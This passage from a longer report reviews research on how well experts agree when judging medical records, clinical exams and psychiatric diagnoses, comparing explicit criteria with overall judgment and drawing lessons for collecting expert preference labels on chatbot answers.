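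A developer can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether disagreement comes from random error or from consistent differences between experts. Two experts drawn at random from the panel that judged X, Y and Z agree on 52% of comparisons between X and Y, 52% of those between X and Z, and all of those between Y and Z, for an average of 68%. These experts made no errors, but a developer who attributed their disagreement to random error would collect about 2.8 times as many labels, which would only make the developer more certain that Y comes first. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to record who gave each label and show some pairs to the same experts again. Experts who err at random will often reverse themselves, while cautious experts will choose Y over X every time.

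## Medical record reviews: explicit criteria against overall judgment

Clinicians judged each other's work from written records long before they were asked to rate chatbots. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, trace the first systematic attempts to 1912. A reviewer reads the notes that staff made during a patient's hospital stay and judges the quality of care. In a holistic (or implicit) review, the reviewer judges the care overall, by personal standards. In a criterion-based (or explicit) review, the reviewer checks the notes against a list of things that staff should have done, and the score is the share of them that the notes record.

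Rating a chatbot's medical answer is similar to reviewing a medical record. In both, an expert has to weigh errors and omissions using only what the text contains, without an answer key. But notes are only a record of care, so reviewers can't tell whether an unrecorded test was done. Reviewers also often know how the patient fared, and a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look worse. And they score one record at a time rather than choosing between two.

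### Agreement across many studies

Lilford, Edwards and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-rater reliability of case-note audit*, collected 26 papers in which two or three raters had independently judged the quality of care. The papers provided 66 comparisons, with mean kappas between 0.32 and 0.70. Raters agreed more when they had explicit criteria. They also agreed more about outcomes, including adverse effects, than about errors in the process of care. Hutchinson and colleagues quote the paper's average kappas for structured implicit review as 0.35 for the process of care and 0.39 for causality, each with a standard deviation of 0.19.

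Those averages come from different studies, with different reviewers, patients and definitions of an error. Lilford and colleagues found that kappa was associated with how common errors were, so some of the advantage of explicit criteria could come from differences in error rates. They suggest that researchers consider the tetrachoric correlation instead. It assumes that each yes-or-no verdict depends on whether a hidden continuous score passes a cut-off, and estimates how strongly the raters' hidden scores correlate. They also warn that publication bias may have inflated the kappas.

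Research on adverse events, meaning harm that results from care and not from the illness, comes closer to the common belief that reviewers agree more on facts than on quality. Many reviewers look for triggers, which are clues in the notes that something may have gone wrong, and then decide whether it did. Pooled across studies, kappa for detecting adverse events is 0.65 with the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 with the Harvard Medical Practice Study method. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study from the Netherlands, reviewers could reproduce the detection of adverse events but not the judgments about whether the harm was preventable. Even detection takes some judgment, though, because the reviewer has to decide whether the care caused the harm.

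Reviewers can also agree well on matters that sound subjective if someone has defined them narrowly. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers looked for non-technical errors in 430 deaths after surgery. Kappa was 0.79 for failures of situational awareness, 0.85 for decision-making, 0.89 for communication and teamwork, and 0.92 for leadership. For all four domains together it was 0.69. A drop like this is expected, because two reviewers who agree on 95% of verdicts in each of four unrelated domains will agree on all four in only 81% of cases.

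### The same notes read both ways

To find out what explicit criteria contribute, researchers need the same people to judge the same records with and without them. Hutchinson and colleagues did this in nine English hospitals. Their 38 reviewers were doctors in specialist training, nurses and other clinical staff, and audit staff without clinical training. Together they read the notes of 684 patients who had come to hospital with worsening heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition.

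Each reviewer first commented on the care and scored it overall from 1 to 10, then went through the notes again using 33 criteria for heart failure or 37 for COPD. The researchers had based these criteria on national guidelines and expert opinion. The criteria covered only whether the notes recorded particular items, not whether the care was good. All reviewers had a day of training, but the researchers deliberately did not try to align their personal standards.

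Within each profession, reviewers agreed better on the criteria. For doctors, the average ICC was 0.52 for the overall score and 0.88 for the share of criteria met. For nurses and other clinical staff the figures were 0.46 and 0.74, and for audit staff 0.47 and 0.61. The results for nine groups of reviewers who used both methods are much less uniform:

| Reviewers | Condition | Notes shared (overall score / criteria) | ICC, overall score | ICC, criteria |
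|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | Heart failure | 49 / 46 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Two doctors | COPD | 48 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Two doctors | Heart failure | 18 / 14 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Two doctors | Heart failure | 12 / 12 | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 21 / 21 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 49 / 48 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 26 / 25 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
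| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 48 / 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Two audit staff | COPD | 48 / 29 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The 0.88 for doctors depends on one pair who shared only 14 sets of notes. Hutchinson and colleagues gave more weight to more precise estimates, and an ICC appears more precise the closer it is to 1. Since the other doctors reached only 0.64 or 0.65, this pair must have carried about three quarters of the weight. Weighting each group by the number of notes it shared lowers the doctors' averages considerably, to 0.34 for the overall score and 0.68 for the criteria, but hardly changes the gap between the methods. Under the normal model used earlier to convert reliability into a rate of agreement, two doctors would put roughly 61% of random pairs of records in the same order by overall score, and 74% by criteria.

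Criteria seem to have helped most where reviewers disagreed most. Six of the nine groups agreed more when they used criteria, and the other three had agreed most on the overall score. Chance probably explains some of this pattern, because a group with an unusually low first result will tend to do better on any second measurement. The individual estimates for the smallest groups are also imprecise. For the two doctors with an ICC of −0.44, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to 0.15.

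The comparison between the methods wasn't entirely even. Hutchinson and colleagues converted the overall scores to ranks, which removes differences in strictness, but they left the criterion scores unranked. This may have held the criteria back. The order of the reviews may have favored them, since reviewers always used the criteria on notes they had already read once. (The researchers chose this order so that the criteria would not influence the overall verdict.)

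The ICC measures agreement only on the total score, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to train on separate criteria. Two reviewers who each mark 25 of 32 criteria as met have identical scores, but they may disagree about as many as 14 of the criteria.

Criteria didn't save doctors much time either. Doctors needed about 19 minutes per COPD record for the overall review and 20 for the criteria. For heart failure records, they needed about 24 minutes for the overall review and 21 for the criteria. These times don't include writing the criteria.

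### Reviewers from different professions

When people from different professions gave the same notes an overall score, the ICC was 0.43 between doctors and clinical staff such as nurses, 0.43 between clinical and audit staff, and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. For the admission phase alone, the figures were 0.23, −0.12 and −0.01, in the same order.

The written comments suggest a reason. Doctors mostly assessed diagnosis and treatment. Nurses wrote more about care plans, observations, discharge and what staff had told the patient, while audit staff tended to list what had happened. Among the overall comments on COPD patients, 93% of doctors' comments contained an explicit judgment or a more developed view of the care, compared with 69% of those by clinical staff and 46% of those by audit staff. Each profession may therefore have been answering a somewhat different question on the same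 ten-point scale. A developer who hires "clinicians" to label answers could have the same problem, with each rater's profession as hidden context.

Hutchinson and colleagues see some benefit in these differences. For serious incidents, they propose that a doctor and a nurse review the notes together. They would see low agreement between the two as a reason to use both, because each may notice what the other would miss.

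### What the criteria left out

More than 100 of the holistic reviews judged the care unsatisfactory. Very few of these cases involved a distinct adverse event, such as a missed diagnosis or a decision to give the wrong drug. Reviewers much more often described minor shortcomings that ran through the whole stay and together put the patient at risk. They also noticed when one team corrected the previous team's mistake. A checklist that records each item as present or absent can miss both, especially if nobody anticipated that combination of faults.

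Overall scores also varied more than criteria-based scores. Reviewers' overall verdicts tended to be harsher than the criteria implied at the lower end of the range and more generous at the upper end. This might be because reviewers took more into account when judging overall, as Hutchinson and colleagues suggest, or because they exaggerate when they form an overall impression.

The two methods produced similar average scores. With overall scores converted to percentages, the mean was 75.0% for holistic reviews and 77.6% for criteria-based reviews. Hutchinson and colleagues interpret the lack of a significant difference among doctors and audit staff as a reasonable level of agreement between the methods. This is a weak test because a reward model learns from the order in which patients are ranked, and two methods can have the same average but rank patients in completely different orders.

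### Neither score tracked outcomes

Better agreement would be more valuable if the scores were also more accurate. In the second part of their project, Hutchinson and colleagues tested whether the scores were linked to patient outcomes. Doctors in 20 hospitals reviewed the notes of 1,565 patients, using both methods at once. Half of the hospitals came from the quarter with the lowest death rates for the two conditions, and half from the quarter with the highest.

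| | Low-mortality hospitals | High-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| COPD, overall score (1 to 6) | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| COPD, criteria met (of 13) | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Heart failure, overall score (1 to 6) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Heart failure, criteria met (of 11) | 8.0 | 7.8 |

All four differences were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each reviewer's habits. Correlations with other hospital data were inconsistent. For heart failure, overall scores were higher in hospitals that met more national targets (a correlation of 0.77), but criterion scores were higher in hospitals where more staff said they did not know the system for reporting errors (0.62). The researchers tested many such correlations, so some will have arisen by chance.

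This doesn't show that the reviews were invalid. Death rates also depend on how ill and how old the patients were, and patients can die despite excellent care or survive poor care. The outcome data also described whole hospitals, not the individual patients whose notes the doctors had read. Still, the explicit criteria were more reliable than overall judgment but were not shown to predict outcomes any better.

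### A checklist that didn't help

Explicit criteria had no advantage over overall judgment in a study at a hospital outpatient clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria. Aujla, Ilori and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors' clinical and interpersonal skills*, filmed 142 consultations by nine doctors. Two medically trained coders independently watched every video, filled in a checklist and rated the overall quality of care on a five-point scale.

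The coders gave the same overall rating to 44% of consultations, with a weighted kappa of 0.26. The checklist was no more reliable. Differences between doctors accounted for 2% of the variance in its scores, differences between consultations for 22%, and noise for the rest, so a single checklist score had a reliability of 0.24.

One likely cause is that the coders chose which of the criteria for a patient's symptoms to apply. They typically used six criteria per consultation, including only one about symptoms. Suppose one coder checks six items and finds that the doctor did all of them, while another checks the same six and two more that the doctor omitted. Their scores are 100% and 75%, although they agree about everything that happened. The more criteria a coder used, the lower the score tended to be.

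A high coefficient was also hard to reach because care was uniformly good. Both coders' median checklist score was 100%, which left few real differences to detect. Aujla and colleagues add that one coder was a retired expert and the other a more junior physician. They calculate that at this level of reliability, reaching 0.8 would require averaging 12 independent reviews.

Nevertheless, the two methods seem to have measured much the same thing. Aujla and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the scores consultations would have received without measurement noise. These "true" scores on the checklist and the overall scale correlated at 0.90. Measurement noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about 0.25 here. One coder's overall rating and the other's checklist score would therefore correlate at only about 0.22.

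The 0.90 may be too high. Each coder gave both scores to the same video, so a favorable impression of a doctor could have raised both, and this would inflate the estimate unless the model separates such shared errors from real quality. If the figure is roughly right, an overall rating may do as well as a checklist for comparing clinics, where researchers can average many reviews. Aujla and colleagues raise this possibility, since an overall rating is also simpler to maintain.

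### Written reasons for each phase of care

Structured judgment review is a compromise between explicit criteria and a single overall verdict. *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. The reviewer divides the hospital stay into admission, initial management and later management, writes a short judgment on each phase and scores it from 1 to 6, then adds an overall comment and score. Each score has a description. For instance, care that fell short in one significant area gets a 3, and care that fell short in more than two minor areas gets a 4. Reviewers still decide for themselves what counts as significant.

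In a review of one COPD patient who died, the reviewer gave 4 for admission, 4 for initial management, 2 for later management and 3 overall. The overall score alone would have hidden the difference between early and later care. The reviewer praised the early treatment with steroids, antibiotics and nebulisers, but criticised staff for not stepping up treatment until the patient was in severe respiratory failure, and said that an earlier referral to intensive care might have changed the outcome. The separate scores and comments let someone who disagreed with the 3 see which claim to dispute.

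Of the reviewers' comments on the notes of 119 patients who died, 83% were explicit judgments, and these generally matched the scores. Cases with an overall score of 1 had 0.28 positive comments for every negative one, and cases with a score of 6 had about 21. The reviewers were therefore consistent with themselves, but the results don't show whether they agreed with one another, because only one physician read each set of notes.

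Hutchinson and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.52 for agreement between physicians, from their earlier comparison of the two methods. The "holistic" reviews in that comparison included separate phases and written comments, so 0.52 is the reliability of overall judgment with this added structure. It falls to 0.34 when the groups are weighted by their number of notes. No group gave only a score, so the comparison can't show whether writing reasons improves agreement.

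Agreement also appears to vary with the illness. According to *Profiling quality of care*, a single structured review is moderately reliable for conditions with good evidence on treatment, such as diabetes and hypertension. It advises more caution with COPD and short acute illnesses. If that is right, experts agree more easily where their profession has already settled on a standard, whichever review form they use. Reviewers' general attitudes may matter less. Te (2021), in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*, found that the attitudes he measured did not significantly influence clinicians' verdicts, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

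### From patient notes to AI answers

An AI developer could copy the English study's most useful feature by having the same experts judge the same answers with and without criteria. Ideally, half of the experts would use the criteria first. The developer should also report agreement on each criterion, not only on the total.

The coefficients don't carry over to chatbot answers. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range of care in their sample, with up to 15% of holistic reviews giving a score of 1 or 2, probably raised their ICCs. A set of chatbot answers may vary less in quality, as the consultations in Ibadan did. The percentages for pairs of records are also only estimates, based on scores given to each record separately.

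The English reviewers also had the advantage that all their patients had one of two conditions, so the researchers could write two lists of criteria and use them hundreds of times. Chatbot developers usually lack this advantage because people ask chatbots about almost anything. Developers must either write new criteria for each question or use general ones and let raters decide which apply, as the coders in Ibadan did. Examiners of clinical skills avoid this difficulty because they can show every candidate the same patient and use one checklist.

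## Skills examinations and psychiatric diagnosis: the limits of structure

Medical trainees often take practical examinations with a series of stations. They may question an actor playing a patient at one station and put a tube into a mannequin's vein at the next, and an examiner watches and scores them at each.

Examiners score the trainees in two ways. With a checklist, the examiner marks observable actions, such as washing hands or asking about allergies, as done or not done. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* points out that every task needs its own checklist. With a global rating scale, the examiner gives a single score for the whole performance or rates a few broad aspects of it, such as organisation and communication, and can use the same scale for every task. Rating separate aspects adds some structure, but the examiner still decides what good organisation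 looks like.

### Similar agreement, different stability

Ilgen and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies that had used both forms to score physicians and trainees in simulations. About half of the studies concerned surgery, and most of the others concerned endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia. The pooled reliabilities, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Reliability | Checklists | Global scales |
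|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Between stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |

Checklists barely improved agreement between raters, whereas explicit criteria had made a large difference in the English case-note reviews, plausibly because a simulation already limits what raters have to judge. Examiners who watch someone tie a surgical knot have less room to disagree about what matters than doctors who read the notes of a whole hospital stay.

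Reliability between stations is a different quantity, because it measures whether trainees who do well at one station also do well at others. A trainee's score at a station can be divided into three parts:

score = general skill + performance specific to this station + rater error

Two examiners at the same station see the same performance, so general skill and station-specific performance both count as real differences between trainees. Only general skill carries over to the next station. In the following example, with invented variances, raters agree equally well on both forms, but the checklist depends more on the station:

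| | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from general skill | 3.5 | 5 |
| Variance specific to the station | 4.5 | 3 |
| Variance from rater error | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability between raters | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of one station | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of the average of four stations | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Checklist scores probably depend more on the station than global ratings do, because the checklists for suturing and resuscitation share hardly any items, whereas a global scale uses the same headings at every station. A trainee who practised suturing last week gains checklist points from that practice only at the suturing station.

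Greater stability is an advantage only if it reflects the trainees' skill. Examiners impressed by a confident manner would also give the same trainees high scores at every station and on every item, which would produce high figures in the last two rows of the pooled results, so we can't tell from those results whether examiners were scoring skill or manner.

Agreement between raters is the more relevant figure for preference labels, because experts compare two answers to the same question. Stability across tasks matters more to a developer who wants to use a limited set of questions to find out which of two chatbots is better overall.

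Scores on the checklist and the global scale correlated at 0.76. Under the normal model used earlier, the two forms would put about 77% of random pairs of trainees in the same order, so switching forms would reverse almost one label in four. Much of this disagreement could be rater error, since correcting for the pooled reliabilities between raters raises the correlation to about 0.96. However, one examiner's impression may have influenced both forms, as it may have in Ibadan.

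### The item can matter more than the form

In one Dutch course for family-practice residents, the checklist was among the least reliable instruments. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied residents who had to pass a 15-minute emergency scenario with a simulated patient. Each scenario's checklist contained about ten critical decisions, such as recognising a blocked airway, and raters marked each for correctness and timeliness. They also scored nine competencies from 1 to 7 and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Eight specialists, including surgeons and anaesthesiologists, then independently scored videos of 22 residents.

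| Instrument | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, correct | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist, timely | 0.39 | 5 |
| Clinical competencies (6 items) | 0.49 | 4 |
| Communication (3 items) | 0.27 | 13 |
| Overall score | 0.50 | 4 |

When the researchers discussed the results with the raters, they found that the raters disagreed about whether some checklist items were relevant, probably because they came from different specialties. A yes-or-no item can therefore require a professional opinion. For example, a surgeon and an anaesthesiologist may both see the resident give oxygen a minute late but disagree about whether this counts as correct.

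The low checklist ICCs may also reflect how little the residents differed. In the two scenarios shown in the videos, examiners scoring live had found that residents met 92% and 96% of the checklist items. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that checklists in general are not reliable or valid enough and that examiners should replace them with more global scales. That goes too far for a study of 22 videos, particularly as the pooled reliability of checklists in Ilgen's review was 0.81.

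Their results also support part of the common belief about facts and quality. On the same seven-point scale, the same raters had an ICC of 0.49 for clinical skill and 0.27 for communication.

The task made more difference than the form in a study at Heidelberg University's hospital. Bugaj, Nikendei and colleagues (2018), in *Ready to run the wards?*, filmed 24 final-year medical students as they carried out four activities with real patients. Two specially trained physicians scored the videos with a checklist and a global scale suited to each activity. The researchers measured agreement as the correlation between the physicians' rankings of the students, so differences in strictness did not count:

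| Activity | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Inserting an intravenous line | 0.83 | 0.88 |

For any one activity, the two forms' correlations differ by at most 0.13, but the checklist correlations span almost 0.5 across activities. Inserting a line follows a known sequence and visibly succeeds or fails, whereas a history depends on what the patient says, and two good doctors can take it in different directions. With only 24 students, the individual correlations are imprecise, so the small differences between forms may well be due to chance.

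*Improving international medical students' communication skills in psychosomatic care* (Sgrott, Nikendei and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in rater agreement within a single checklist. Three raters watched 78 videos of students interviewing actors who portrayed depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a coefficient less prone to the kappa paradox. AC2 is often higher than kappa when one verdict is common, so the AC2 values should be compared with one another and not with the kappas of other studies.

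| What the raters scored | Form | Agreement (AC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | Checklist | 0.88 |
| Symptoms of PTSD | Checklist | 0.87 |
| History taking | Checklist | 0.72 |
| Building a relationship | Checklist | 0.56 |
| Conversational skills | Checklist | 0.51 |
| Empathy | Global scale | 0.54 |
| Structure of the interview | Global scale | 0.51 |
| Overall | Global scale | 0.53 |

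A student earned a symptom point whenever either person in the conversation mentioned the symptom, so raters only had to listen for it. On the relationship and conversation checklists, raters agreed no better on yes-or-no items than they did on a five-point scale for empathy. Splitting a vague quality into yes-or-no questions evidently doesn't make it less vague. The raters were student tutors and co-authors of the study, not experienced clinicians, and the intervals around the two low checklist figures are wide (0.23 to 0.79 for conversational skills). Even so, the gap between those figures and the ones for symptoms is too large to dismiss.

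A developer who writes a rubric for chatbot answers can therefore expect raters to agree closely on a criterion such as "mentions that the drug can harm the kidneys". But scoring "shows concern for the patient" as a separate criterion may not produce any more agreement than judging it as part of an overall score.

### Do checklists miss expertise?

A stronger argument for global ratings than reliability is that checklists give trainees points for being thorough, which is how novices approach a problem. Experts are highly accurate but not necessarily thorough. Dankbaar and colleagues explain that a checklist tends to capture only whether an action occurred, while a rating scale requires the examiner to interpret it.

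A checklist for patients with chest pain might have 20 questions. A student who asks all of them scores 100%, while a cardiologist who asks six, recognizes a heart attack and starts treatment scores 30%. Any two examiners would agree on these scores, and so would both rank the student above the cardiologist. If the scores became preference labels, a reward model would learn to favor long answers that cover everything over short ones that get to the point.

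Sgrott and colleagues found some evidence that fits this argument. After three days of training, students asked fewer questions (about 21 per interview, down from 25) and interrupted less. Their checklist scores did not change significantly, but their global scores improved slightly, from 1.79 to 1.67 on a scale where 1 is excellent. The evidence is weak because the study had no control group and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

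Defenders of checklists can reply that the cardiologist's problem lies in the scoring. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, says that the checklist has developed beyond a series of yes-or-no items. Newer ones focus on the key features of a case or group small actions into larger items, which can carry different weights. If recognising the heart attack were worth 15 points and each question one point, the cardiologist would score 21 out of 35 and a student who missed the diagnosis would score 20. But the result then depends on the weights, and agreement between examiners can't show whether the weights are sensible.

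There is also direct evidence that checklists can register growing expertise. Examiners used both checklists and global ratings to score internal medicine residents from four years of training at 27 stations. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and only one station showed a rise in global scores but not in checklist scores. Ilgen and colleagues likewise found that checklists distinguished between trainees better than earlier research had suggested. However, residents are still learning, and the argument concerns people like the cardiologist, who stopped using the novice's method long ago.

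Global scales may miss expertise too. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, acknowledges the theory that checklists are too detailed, but warns that a generic scale may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. A heading such as "organisation" fits every station because it leaves out what is particular to each. A scale written for a specific case could avoid this, but every case would need a new one.

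### What written criteria were meant to fix in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have no blood test for depression or schizophrenia, so they rely on judgment to diagnose them. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes how poorly psychiatrists agreed in the mid-twentieth century. In four studies of specific diagnoses, each with 90 to 426 patients, two psychiatrists agreed on the diagnosis for about 50% to 63% of patients.

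One research team studied why psychiatrists disagreed about diagnoses. A psychiatrist interviewed a patient, a second interviewed the same patient a few minutes later, and the two then discussed why they had disagreed. They attributed 5% of disagreements to patients who had given inconsistent information, 32.5% to inconsistency by the clinician, and 62.5% to the diagnostic categories, which the manuals of the time described only briefly.

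In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, DSM-III, which gave detailed criteria for many disorders to define the categories precisely. A major depressive episode, for example, came to require two weeks of depressed mood or loss of pleasure, plus four further symptoms from a list that includes insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration.

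Structured interviews were meant to make clinicians more consistent. Aboraya and colleagues explain that in an open interview, a clinician tends to pursue whatever is most pressing that day, so the same patient may be diagnosed with depression at one visit and PTSD at the next. *A Comparison of Some Aspects of Structured and Unstructured Psychiatric Interviews* found that free-style interviews varied in emphasis between interviewers and covered psychiatric problems less fully. A structured interview prescribes the questions, so every clinician asks about sleep and flashbacks whether or not the patient brings them up.

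### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested how well clinicians agreed when they used the new criteria in ordinary practice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design. At 11 academic centres, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. A second clinician, who did not know the first one's diagnosis, interviewed more than 86% of the patients again, between four hours and two weeks later. The clinicians received only the training that any clinician could expect after publication. They conducted their usual interviews, without prescribed questions, and then used a computerised checklist to record which criteria the patient met.

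The results appear in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). Of 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate, five had a kappa between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20. Some of the results for adults were:

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
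| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

About 30% of patients at the four sites that assessed major depression had the disorder. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means a second clinician would confirm the first one's diagnosis of depression only about half the time, compared with 30% by chance. For PTSD, the second clinician would confirm the diagnosis about 80% of the time.

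The detailed criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so untested wording could not explain the result. An editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called that result "obviously a problem".

The field-trial researchers point to patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD in the same patient, while a colleague thinks PTSD explains all the symptoms. They agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses, even if they recorded the same symptoms. Clinicians can use criteria to establish that a patient sleeps badly and still disagree about which disorder explains it. Depression also takes many forms.

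DSM-III had dealt with this conflict by ranking the disorders. A diagnosis of major depression, for instance, overrode one of PTSD or generalized anxiety. Later editions dropped much of the ranking because it discarded useful information about patients. A rubric designer can also raise agreement by ruling that one kind of fault always outweighs another, but this would lose information too.

The ranking complicates a dispute about how much agreement is acceptable. The statisticians and psychiatrists behind the field trials considered a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 realistic and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, and his colleagues objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, that the DSM-III trial had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 when different clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. They argued that if ordinary clinicians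 managed 0.6 then, it is an achievable standard. The DSM-5 researchers note that many diagnoses in the older trial had fewer than six patients, so its analysts had to merge them into broad groups. Merging makes agreement easier, because two clinicians who disagree about which anxiety disorder a patient has still agree that the patient has an anxiety disorder.

David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 revision, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". Fourteen of the 23 diagnoses fit that description on the trials' own scale, where a kappa of 0.40 counts as good.

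Kappas from the DSM-5 field trials probably understate how well the same clinicians would have agreed about a fixed text, such as a chatbot's answer. Psychiatric News explains that earlier trials often had several raters review the same material, which leaves out differences in how a patient comes across from one day to another. In the DSM-5 trials, those differences counted as disagreement.

### Adding fixed questions to the criteria

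*Inpatient diagnostic assessments* (2001) compared structured and unstructured interviews. Three clinicians independently diagnosed 56 hospital patients. One used the traditional open interview, another the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, and the third a computer-assisted structured interview. The three then used all the available information about each patient to agree on a consensus diagnosis.

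| Method | Agreement with the consensus | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional interview | 53.8% | 0.43 |
| Structured Clinical Interview for DSM | 85.7% | 0.82 |
| Computer-assisted interview | 85.7% | 0.81 |

The difference is large, but the design favored the structured interviews. The three clinicians who made the diagnoses also formed the consensus, and two of them had used a structured method. If those two had agreed and outvoted the third, the traditional interview would have looked inaccurate even when it was right. Each clinician also used a different method, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the interview from that of the clinician. And it measured agreement with a consensus, not whether two clinicians using the same method would agree.

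Evidence on that last point comes from studies in which patients had the same structured interview twice. A meta-analysis by Weiyi Xie and colleagues pooled 46 such studies with 8,146 participants and found a kappa of 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026). Results varied widely between studies. The paper itself, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, reports significantly higher reliability for substance use disorders than for mental disorders. For mental disorders, kappa ranged from 0.55 for psychoses unrelated to mood to 0.74 for bipolar disorder, with depressive disorders at about 0.63, according to NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*.

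For depression, structured interviews reached more than twice the kappa of the DSM-5 trials, where clinicians had written criteria but asked their own questions. The fixed questions may explain much of the gap, but part of it must come from differences in the patients. The DSM-5 trials deliberately included patients with several disorders and unclear symptoms, whom earlier studies often left out.

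Fixed questions also have limits. epocrates' *Repeat psychiatric interviews often shift diagnoses within days* (2026) advises clinicians not to rely on a single structured interview, particularly for conditions defined by subjective experience. A structured interview ensures that every clinician asks about hopelessness, but the patient may describe it differently the next time, and two clinicians may disagree about how severe it must be to count.

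Experts who rate a chatbot's answer all have the same text, so they don't have to draw information out of a patient, but they may still examine the text differently. If one physician looks up the recommended dose and another trusts the answer, they can disagree about a fact even with identical criteria. To prevent this, a rubric would have to include an instruction to look up the dose.

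## Do experts agree more about facts than about quality in AI answers?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day without a prescription. The chatbot gives the correct figure, clearly and kindly, but doesn't mention that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. Physicians who review this answer may all agree that the figure is correct but disagree about whether the missing warning counts as an error, how serious the omission is, and how good the answer is overall.

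If experts agree more about facts than about quality, they should agree most on the figure and least on the overall verdict. Few studies separate the four questions. A label such as "incorrect" or "unsafe" usually covers at least two of them, so it matters what the researchers told the raters to count.

### Correctness with the answer in view

The best evidence for the common belief that experts agree more about facts than about quality comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Five language models answered medical flashcards, each with one piece of information left out. Ten German physicians each marked the models' answers to 200 flashcards as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. The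 physicians agreed much less on whether each question was easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, compared with 0.60 for correctness.

Conditions favored agreement, though, because the physicians could see the flashcard's own answer and mostly had to decide whether two short texts meant the same thing. Psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly even about correctness. The gap between 0.21 and 0.60 is also not a comparison of facts and quality in the same answer, because difficulty is a property of the question.

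The 16% of verdicts on which the physicians disagreed may not involve false statements either. Their instructions were to mark an answer as incorrect if it contained an error, left out something necessary or was too vague. Two physicians who both knew an answer was true could still give it opposite labels because one wanted more detail.

The kappa also leaves out abstentions. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Most preference labeling tasks don't let experts abstain. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients side by side in 41 scenarios, and a gastroenterologist called 22 of the pairs "comparable", mostly when the complaint lay outside gastroenterology. On the other 19 scenarios, the three physicians agreed much more closely. Forcing a choice would have produced 22 labels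 from a physician who didn't feel able to judge.

Experts can disagree even when they have the source in front of them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), specialists answered multiple-choice questions about papers on microbes and cancer, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.34. Only three experts answered each question, so one stray answer could lower alpha considerably. Appraising a paper also takes more judgment than copying a number from it.

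### Yes-or-no criteria that hide a judgment

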